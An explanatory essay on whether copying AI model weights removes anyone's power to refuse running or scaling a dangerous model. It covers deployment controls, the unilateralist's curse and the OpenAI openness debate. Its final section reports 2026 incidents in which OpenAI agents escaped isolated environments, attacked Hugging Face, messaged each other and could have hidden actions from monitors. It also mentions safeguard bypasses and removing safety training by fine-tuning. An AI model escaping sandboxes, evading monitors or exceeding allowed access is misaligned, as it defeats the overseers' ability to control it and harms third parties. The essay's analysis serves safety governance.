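# Whether widely copied AI models leave anyone able to refuse to run or scale an unsafe system

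## What it takes to refuse to run or scale an AI model

A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers and the software that runs it. Some developers keep the file on computers they control and let people use the model over the internet, while others publish the file for anyone to download. The difference matters most if a model turns out to be dangerous after training. A company with the only copy can switch the model off. If thousands of people have copies, each of them can stop using their own, but it is much less clear that anyone can decide for all of them that the model should not run or should get no more hardware.

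### Weights and the hardware to run them

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, which hold whatever the model has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts contributed to, describes a model as layers of simple, connected processing units. Each weight is the strength of one connection. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

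Training finds good values for a model's parameters. Its main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the size of the top downloadable models as around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and the owner still has the original and may never find out about the copy. Barnett also points out that developers make many copies during ordinary training, because they spread the model over many chips and repeatedly save its state.

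Anyone with a usable copy of a model's weights is a holder of the model. To run it, meaning to use it to produce outputs or actions (researchers call this inference), a holder also needs software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, chips with enough memory, and electricity. Software is rarely an obstacle. Meta, for instance, publishes the code for running its Llama models, though not the code for training them. Chips are a bigger obstacle, but running a model takes far fewer of them than training it. According to Barnett, a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a single cluster of only a few, though the largest downloadable models still need more than a home computer. Holders without such a cluster can rent one from a cloud company.

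### Running, scaling and training further

Someone who holds a copy of a model must decide whether to run it, whether to run it on more hardware, and whether to train it further. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) makes a similar division for governments, treating the powers to restrict training, running, and changes after the main training as separate capacities. It notes that once a dangerous model exists, rules about training matter less and governments have to concern themselves with who runs it.

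Running a model at all takes the least hardware, so it is the hardest thing to prevent. With more hardware, someone who holds the same weights can run many copies side by side and let each copy work longer on a problem. Working longer can make the model more capable as well as more productive. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science when models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. A model that looks harmless on a handful of chips may therefore be more dangerous on ten thousand. Barnett observes that if dangerous performance needs a great deal of hardware, it may be possible only in large clusters, which are easier to find and watch. Somebody might then be able to enforce a refusal to scale a model without being able to enforce a refusal to run it.

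Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, costs a small fraction of the original training and can change the model's behaviour considerably. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. The developer's tests of the original model are weak evidence of how such a version will behave. For this reason, Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model includes models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help build one that could, and any model that somebody could modify to do either. A refusal that covered only the original weights, and not modified versions, would leave a large gap.

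### What a developer can do after launch

Only the developer and its hosting partners hold a closed model's weights, and everyone else uses the model over a network. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are free to everyone. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the most important boundary for control at the point where the public can download the weights. The developer keeps some control over how people use a model with more restricted access, but has no reliable way to intervene once the weights are public.

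Developers have reasons to release a model's weights. Open weights let researchers with little money study a leading model, let programmers adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect, and let a hospital or law firm keep sensitive data on its own machines. Anything that restores the power to refuse is likely to reduce some of these benefits.

A developer that hosts its own model has extensive controls over it. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, lists these controls. The developer can block particular users, admit only approved ones, or cap how many requests users send. It can filter the model's outputs, take away its access to other software, or forbid its use where a failure would do great harm. It can also shut the model down. The paper describes several degrees of shutdown: withdrawing the model from the market, cutting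 the power to the machines that host it, destroying the data and systems that make it up, and barring any relaunch until an independent reviewer approves.

Toh and Jain go through a similar list and observe that the developer loses all of these controls over a copy once somebody downloads it, which leaves only weak ones.

| Control | Over a model the developer hosts | Over a copy in other hands |
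|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Sees requests and can investigate abuse | Sees nothing unless the holder reports it |
| Limit | Caps use, filters outputs, removes tools | Can ask holders to keep limits, which they can remove |
| Patch | Changes the model or its filters for every user at once | Can publish a new version, which holders may ignore |
| Revoke access | Closes accounts | Can ask websites to take the file down; existing copies stay |
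| Switch off | Ends the service for everyone | Can switch off only its own copy |

One qualification to the entry on revoking access is that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people look for models, can remove a file. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does little to stop a determined person who already has the file or knows someone who does.

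Events in June 2026 show how fast these controls work on a hosted model. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by that night the company had moved to disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time. The government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards to make the model find software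 vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied, though it said it thought the concern was misplaced.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The US government then lifted the restrictions, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and Fable came back on 1 July. Within three weeks, the government had stopped public use of the model, and Anthropic had patched it and put it back.

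While looking into the complaint, Anthropic tested other models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a company known for publishing its models' weights. An equally blunt letter might have led Moonshot AI to close its own service, but the company could not have switched off copies on other people's machines or put a new classifier in front of them.

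When a developer shuts down a hosted model, its customers' software stops working and some customers leave for competitors. *Deployment Corrections* lists loss of life as a possible result in certain industries. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on them. A company whose model runs inside thousands of other products will find the decision harder, and may leave the model running even if it is able to shut it down.

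### Binding refusal

A refusal to run or scale a model is binding if nobody runs or scales it afterward. A holder that switches off its own copy stops only that copy. If it is the only holder, this is also a binding refusal, which is probably why people confuse the two. If there are two holders, both have to refuse. If there are thousands of anonymous holders, nobody can list everyone whose agreement is needed.

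Anthropic's shutdown was fairly close to binding, at least for the public, though the company still had the weights and could restart the model. It acted under an order that it disagreed with, so the power to refuse can belong to someone other than whoever holds the weights.

When a small group holds a model's weights, rather than one holder or the whole public, Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading beyond the group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that no member had made a further copy. Even if every holder erased the model, none of them could prove it to the others, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. This is a particular problem for cautious holders, who would gladly stop if everyone else stopped but can't tell whether they have.

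### The argument in numbered form

The argument that copying an AI model removes the power to refuse to run or scale it goes back to objections to OpenAI's 2015 founding plan to share its work. Its steps are as follows.

1. A model may prove too dangerous to run or to scale, and people may learn this only after others have obtained the weights.
2. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough hardware can run the model, and with more hardware can scale it, without asking permission.
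3. Copies cost almost nothing to make, and nobody can recall them all or confirm that their holders have destroyed them.
4. Among many holders, at least one will probably run or scale the model even if the rest refuse.
5. No single party has the means to stop every holder.

Therefore, once many parties hold a copy, nobody can make a binding refusal. Each holder can decide only about its own.

*Deployment Corrections* describes two ways the late discovery in premise 1 can happen. Tests before launch can miss a danger, or users can create one afterwards by connecting the model to new tools and finding better ways to direct it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

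Premise 4 can hold even without malice, as long as one holder sincerely believes the model is safe or thinks the benefits justify the danger. Barnett expects people to disagree about how risky a given model is, and owners of highly capable models to be tempted regardless. Premise 5 differs from the others because it concerns the reach of governments and companies more than the nature of software, and new laws or institutions could make it false.

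Four measures are meant to keep refusal possible. Guarding the weights against theft is meant to limit them to one or a few holders. In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and makes a fresh decision before each step, so that it can still stop while few people have the model. Government licensing forbids anyone to train, release or run certain models without an authority's permission, so that one body can refuse on everyone's behalf. Hardware controls are meant to restrict even people who already have the weights, since they can't use them without chips.

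These methods are not equally ready for use. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues saw no technical hurdle to limiting open releases or giving only selected users access, but judged that protecting weights properly would take significant effort. They put chips that report their location in their lowest category, for methods without a working prototype. Hardware controls also have to cover more hardware the later they start. Barnett argues that governments would have to monitor even small clusters to contain a dangerous model that already exists, and concludes that never training such a model would be far less burdensome.

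## The argument as made against OpenAI's plan to share its work

Around 2010, before OpenAI existed, people who discussed advanced AI online already disagreed about whether a developer should publish the source code of a powerful system. Supporters wanted outsiders to be able to check the code for errors. Opponents replied that anyone who could check the code could also launch the system. A developer that keeps its code private decides alone whether the safeguards are good enough. If it publishes the code, each recipient decides separately, perhaps after giving the system different goals, and the system gets launched as soon as the least patient recipient chooses to launch it, whatever the others decide. Both sides were discussing source code and algorithms, not weights.

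### OpenAI's founding plan

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Backers including Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services pledged more than a billion dollars over a long period, according to *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (Levy, 2015), an interview with the company's co-chairs, Musk and Sam Altman.

Altman told Levy that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and that everyone, not just a company like Google, would be able to use it. Musk said that some people favoured many AIs and others a few, and that "probably many is good." Levy then asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that having many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a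 single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Under this answer, somebody will eventually misuse the technology, but the others who have it will limit the damage, so nobody needs the power to refuse on everyone's behalf.

The founders had also privately planned a way to withhold dangerous technology. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a proposal Altman sent Musk three weeks before OpenAI's launch for bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. In March 2016 another founder, Greg Brockman, drafted a reply to a magazine's fact checker saying that giving research away was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. A board with the power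 Altman proposed could make a binding refusal, but only before the technology was released.

### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's answer

The blogger Scott Alexander published the best-known objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), six days after the launch. He imagines people in the 1920s who worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, and they send instructions to every household. A builder who makes a small mistake blows up half the world, and the rest is destroyed within a week.

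He then described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral has less work to do and would win a fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a large lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the system runs.

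Alexander's argument assumed that AI might go from modest to superhuman ability very quickly, which people in the field call a hard takeoff, and that a superhuman system would be hard to control. He agreed that if progress were slow and control easy, sharing could usefully prevent a sole owner from gathering too much power. But he thought that benefit too small to justify the risk, partly because governments tend to act against companies that start to rival them.

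The objection reached OpenAI's founders after someone whose name is omitted from the published emails sent Alexander's post to Musk on 2 January 2016. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied within the hour. He accepted that in a hard takeoff, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware." He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that sharing the science until then was useful for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange after Musk sued, as evidence that he had never thought the mission required publishing the most advanced systems.

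The two sides were closer in private than they looked in public. Sutskever didn't dispute that a careless holder could defeat a careful one. He thought OpenAI could share for some years and stop in time, and in 2019 it temporarily withheld its language model GPT-2.

### Losing the option to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the same plan more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness about code and research to do some good in the near term, but he worried most about the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. If developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front.

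Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of a system works. A developer with a long lead can take that time, but one with several close rivals would lose its lead to somebody less careful. Bostrom expected any large enough pool of rivals to contain at least one team that would go ahead without adequate safeguards. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs, say, a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, because a developer that runs the safe version may fall behind one that doesn't.

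A careful developer that would refuse to run an unsafe system if nobody else could run it may decide, once others can, that refusing would lose it the lead and stop nobody. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay critical of the company, adds that distrust can also make developers rush. A team that trusts itself more than its rival might skip some checks to finish first. The rival notices the hurry, worries about what the first team will release, and hurries as well.

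Bostrom also considered projects that start open and close later, as Sutskever had proposed. Such projects could gain the early benefits of openness and avoid the later risks. But a developer that can close whenever it wants has not committed itself to sharing advanced AI, and the prospect that nobody would monopolise the technology was one of the main reasons for openness. OpenAI therefore couldn't make its promise to share credible without giving up its power to refuse.

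### Yudkowsky's case for a single veto

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for longer than most, wrote a more extreme version of the argument in November 2017, in a document about what a trustworthy project would need. He made it public in 2022. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can.

1. The first project to build AGI will spend at least a year unable to use it safely for the one task that matters most, which is to keep anyone else from destroying the world with a similar system.
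2. During that year, anyone with the code could remove its safeguards, make it more capable at the expense of transparency, and run it at full power. This would destroy the world immediately.
3. If the code leaks to the public, somebody will do this.
4. If it leaks only to several major actors, such as state intelligence agencies, at least one of them will probably misjudge the danger, and each will fear the others.
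5. The project must therefore keep the code secret during that year. Afterwards, one authority must be able to stop every use of AGI that might destroy the world.

Yudkowsky concluded that the code should be kept on machines with no outside connection, in a guarded room, with staff who held something like a government security clearance. The technical leaders should also be ready to erase the disks if their own board suddenly decided to publish.

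His fourth step matters for any attempt to restrict a model to a few holders. Three governments are much easier to negotiate with than thousands of anonymous downloaders, and each might have good reasons not to run a dangerous system. But a government that expects another to run the system first may decide that waiting is riskier than running it. Limiting the number of holders therefore doesn't help much if each one runs the model because the others have it.

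Yudkowsky gave the veto to whoever operates the first AGI, and he was uneasy about this. Those operators could also block very valuable uses, and he thought a bad decision by them might do permanent damage. He therefore listed a trustworthy chain of command as a requirement, along with secrecy.

The argument depends heavily on its first two steps, which Yudkowsky offered as the scenario he considered most likely rather than as findings. If a system with its safeguards removed would do serious but limited harm, a leak would leave time to respond. The argument would then support a more modest claim, that several holders who fear one another are less likely to refuse than a single holder with nobody to fear.

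### The chance that someone runs the model

The effect of adding holders is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose *n* holders have a dangerous model and each independently runs it with probability *p*. Any one of them leaves it alone with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them leave it alone with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one runs it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

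| Holders | Each runs it with probability 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each holder has a 5% chance of running the model, 14 holders are enough to make it more likely than not that somebody will. For a hundred holders to keep the total chance at 5%, each would have to be about one-hundredth as likely to run it. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how likely a typical holder is to run a model it has reason to think is dangerous. But when thousands of people have downloaded a model, even a very low chance per holder gives a high total.

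Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, calculated how often somebody would start a harmful project even if nobody meant harm. In their model, every agent wants the common good and goes ahead with a project only if its value to everyone seems positive. Each agent's estimate of that value includes a random error. With many agents, the highest estimate is likely to be much too high, and one agent acting on it is enough to start the project.

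If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an agent mistakes a harmful project with true value *V*\* for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and *V*\* is −1, so the harm is about the size of a typical error. One agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

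One of their historical examples fairly closely resembles the release of a model. In the mid-1800s, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. He imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and by then Austin could not have undone the release even if he had wanted to.

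### Holders who think alike and holders who confer

The formula assumes that each holder decides independently, but real holders read the same research and may rely on the same safety tests. If they always reached the same conclusion, the chance that at least one of a hundred holders runs the model would be 5%, the same as with a single holder. Suppose instead that half the time everyone follows one shared assessment, which wrongly clears the model 5% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The total for a hundred holders is then about 52%, well below the 99.4% under full independence but still about ten times the risk with a single holder.

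If all hundred holders rely on the same mistaken assessment that the model is safe, they will all run it and none will object. Shared judgement also does not stop a holder who wants to use the model because it is dangerous.

Holders might do better by talking to each other. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents share their evidence where they can, but note several obstacles. The agents may not know who the others are. Sharing the evidence may be dangerous, for instance if it explains how to misuse the technology. And people often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

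Well-meaning agents can also correct for the curse without communicating, just as experienced auction bidders bid less than they think an item is worth. An agent about to act should consider what it would mean if everyone else had looked at the same project and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad projects are equally common, each of four agents should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value to be above 1, instead of above zero. In the example with a true value of −1, this reduces each agent's chance of wrongly acting from 16% to about 2%, and the chance that any of the four acts from about 50% to 9%.

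That is a large improvement, but it requires agents to have some idea of how many others there are and to set a higher threshold for acting even when they feel sure. A single holder who ignores the advice brings back much of the risk.

Another solution is to let one member decide for the group. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to act may do so. If everyone obeyed, only the tallest of a hundred holders could run the model, so the chance that someone runs it would fall from 99.4% to 5%. The rule offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, and nobody would accept it anyway. Bostrom and his colleagues prefer deferring to laws and other institutions that already have authority to decide.

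Requiring every holder's consent would be the opposite mistake, because one holder's error could block a safe and useful model. If each of ten holders independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them does. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" compares this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A workable arrangement needs someone who can refuse on the group's behalf, without giving every member a veto.

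Institutions often keep one actor's misjudgment from causing harm, as Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if most chemists would not, because many later tests are designed to catch dangerous drugs. No single city is likely to start altering the climate over the rest of the world's objections, although one might be able to afford it. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. In 2016 he thought future AI would fit all three descriptions, though the AI of the time did not.

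A widely copied model may be more like the new drug or more like the rabbits, depending on what happens after somebody decides to go ahead. Drug companies need approval and factories before they can sell anything, but a person with a downloaded model and a suitable machine needs neither, unless governments create a similar check on hardware use.

### When many copies might be safer

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the paper, defends unilateral action by listing people who did good by acting against the prevailing view, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that a general rule of conformity might have made history worse. These examples are a good reason not to apply the curse to every disagreement. They carry less weight when the action is running a system that could do irreversible damage on a large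 scale, since a few successes elsewhere wouldn't make up for that damage.

Altman's argument that many AIs would check a bad one is a better reply, because it concerns what happens after somebody has run the model. It can't rest on the claim that copying the model makes it less likely that anyone will run it. If the existing holders behave as before, giving one more party a copy can't lower the chance that somebody runs the model, and may raise it. This is true even when the holders think alike, because a new holder may add a way for the model to be run but doesn't remove any.

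The original developer may not "behave as before," however. Bostrom suggests that developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI, even if a rival builds it first, have less reason to cut corners. A believable promise to share those benefits might therefore make the original developer more patient. But a developer could keep that promise by offering everyone a hosted service, without giving anyone the weights.

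Copies might still reduce the harm when someone does run a dangerous model. Other holders could use theirs to find the same software flaws first, to recognise an attack, or to avoid depending on whoever has the most powerful system. Open-source software has long offered protection against that kind of dependence. When programmers working on the office suite OpenOffice came to distrust its new owner, Oracle, they continued its code as LibreOffice. Making a separate version like this, called a fork, lets users escape a supplier who treats them badly. It doesn't stop a stranger from running a harmful program, although having their own good software may help users defend against it.

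A rough calculation shows how much protection the copies would have to provide. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of running the model, and running it does 100 units of harm. With one holder, the expected harm is 5. With ten, the chance that someone runs it is about 40%, so the expected harm is lower than with one holder only if the other holders' defences remove more than about seven-eighths of the damage. With a hundred holders, those defences would have to remove about 95%.

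The result is very different if the original holder is reckless. Suppose it has a 60% chance of running the model, and it gives copies to nine others who each have a 5% chance. The chance that someone runs it rises only to about 75%, so sharing is worthwhile if the copies reduce the damage by more than about a fifth. This is the strongest point in favour of OpenAI's original plan. People who fear that the first powerful AI will belong to a careless company or an oppressive government gain little from keeping that owner the only one able to refuse, because they don't expect it to refuse.

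How much the defenders could do is much less certain. Bostrom doubts that having many AIs would help with controlling them. Systems copied from the same template may all have the same flaw, so a defender's AI could fail in the same way and at the same time as the attacker's. Openness makes this more likely because it encourages developers to build on one another's designs. He also mentions that some future technology might favour attack so strongly that no number of well-equipped defenders could keep up. An engineered organism, for example, might be cheap to release and nearly impossible to contain. In that case, each additional holder would increase the danger and add almost nothing to the defence.

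The answer may therefore vary with the kind of harm. Copies seem more likely to help against attacks on software than against biological weapons. A defender with the same model can search for the software flaw and repair it, but finding out about a biological threat doesn't produce a vaccine.

### Alexander's revision in 2026

Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026, a month after many of the largest technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, and was now neutral. In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Alexander, 2026), he explains that he and the other early critics of OpenAI didn't yet know how much would depend on computing power and large-scale training. They had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak and let any recipient become a leading developer. Someone who downloads a model's weights today can use the model but can't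 build a better one.

In the 2015 argument, Dr. Amoral could download Dr. Good's plans, finish the job and overtake him. The situation is substantially different for someone who downloads a finished model today but lacks a large stock of chips. They can fine-tune the model but have no practical way to train its successor. The company that made it, or a competitor with similar hardware, still decides whether to build the next one. A refusal among a few large companies to develop more advanced systems could therefore hold even if millions of people had copies of the current ones.

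Alexander also relies on the lag between closed models and equally capable open-weight ones, which he says has stayed at about six months for several years. If the leading closed models are under control, their developers would have that long to warn people and prepare before an open model caught up. He admits that nobody currently knows how to make such models reliably safe, so the closed companies may not be able to use the time well.

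Alexander expects open-weight models to make criminal hacking worse, and perhaps bioterrorism. He still prefers not to spend political effort on a ban, because he thinks governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly to the first small one. In his example, an early attack that killed two people would lead to a ban long before AI could make attacks a thousand times as deadly. That ban could still keep the next, more dangerous model from spreading. His approach is sensible if danger increases in small steps with each model. If a single release were far more dangerous than anything before it, the warning would come after the copies had gone out. Alexander acknowledges that AI might progress too quickly for a small disaster to come first.

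His revision also applies only to holders who lack hardware. In 2016 Sutskever worried about an unscrupulous party with an overwhelming amount of hardware, and Yudkowsky's main examples were the intelligence agencies of major states. A government or large company with its own data centres could run a copied model on a scale ordinary users can't, and could probably use it to speed up its own research.

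## OpenAI's pauses in 2026, when one company held the model

OpenAI twice stopped training or running some of its most advanced models between July and October 2026, and it also shelved a release. Nobody outside the company had the weights of these models, so it could stop them without anyone else's agreement. Critics of OpenAI's founding plan wanted to preserve this power. But the model that did the most damage that summer was one OpenAI had never released or intended to release, so having a single holder was not enough to prevent harm.

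### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on isolated environments to keep the agents off the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that were stuck got onto the internet to look for the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model was responsible for most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some of it.

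Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were probably the attackers, although its staff had already seen several signs of trouble.

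| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert led to a test run whose agents were probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
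| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared software service and overloaded it | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The most important decision came on 27 June, when OpenAI staff had already connected the suspicious activity to the run but judged that it could continue. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to end the run. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. A sole holder's power to refuse is useful only if someone in the company recognises the danger and can get the attention of people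 with the authority to act.

After OpenAI decided to stop the models, it took several more days to do it. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives and had locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another saved version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut that down too. A developer can lose track of its own copies, even though the argument about copying treats a company as one holder, but OpenAI could at least search its own machines for them.

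### The pause in August

OpenAI's next decision concerned Astra, a model that had no part in the July attack. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that those rules required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

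OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons, and said it needed time to better isolate and monitor models in training.

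OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from running in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored this work case by case, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

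OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold because, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release Astra soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities, because it judged the new safeguards sufficient.

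Part of its evidence was a test based on the July attack. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to break in during 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra never tried, which is a large improvement, though on a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew to look for. OpenAI also designed the test, ran it and decided what result would be good enough to proceed.

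OpenAI reported that the pause came at "great cost and delays to frontier research," and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company with OpenAI's revenue, so delays to future models probably cost it much more.

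*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article by 刘 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Altman still expected new models soon and thought the pause would affect later releases. Some shareholders were pressing OpenAI to catch up with Anthropic faster. Its revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some commenters suspected that AI companies might start using safety pauses to explain away training runs that had gone badly. People outside OpenAI had little way to tell whether its pause was really for safety.

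### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another of its research models got onto the internet during training. The model was supposed to be offline, but it exploited a configuration error and reached another company's chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI considered this the first security incident of its kind since the Hugging Face attack. The security requirements OpenAI adopted in August evidently had a gap.

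OpenAI reacted much faster this time. A monitoring system, itself an AI model, detected the incident, and the company stopped the affected run. It then went further than in August by pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for other ways to escape from its research environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company used its strongest models for this work, which suggests that the pause allowed some exceptions. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security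 concerns*. The public learned of this three weeks later.

OpenAI's most important change was to train these models without internet access, which it intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. It said that its agents had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several new weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

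In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its models, called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works:

1. Control Room gives every research job its own identifier. A job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification.
2. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it asks Control Room for permission.
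3. If staff or an automated monitor have stopped the job, Control Room refuses, and the model goes silent within 35 seconds.
4. If Control Room itself fails or comes under attack, all requests to the models fail until it is working again.

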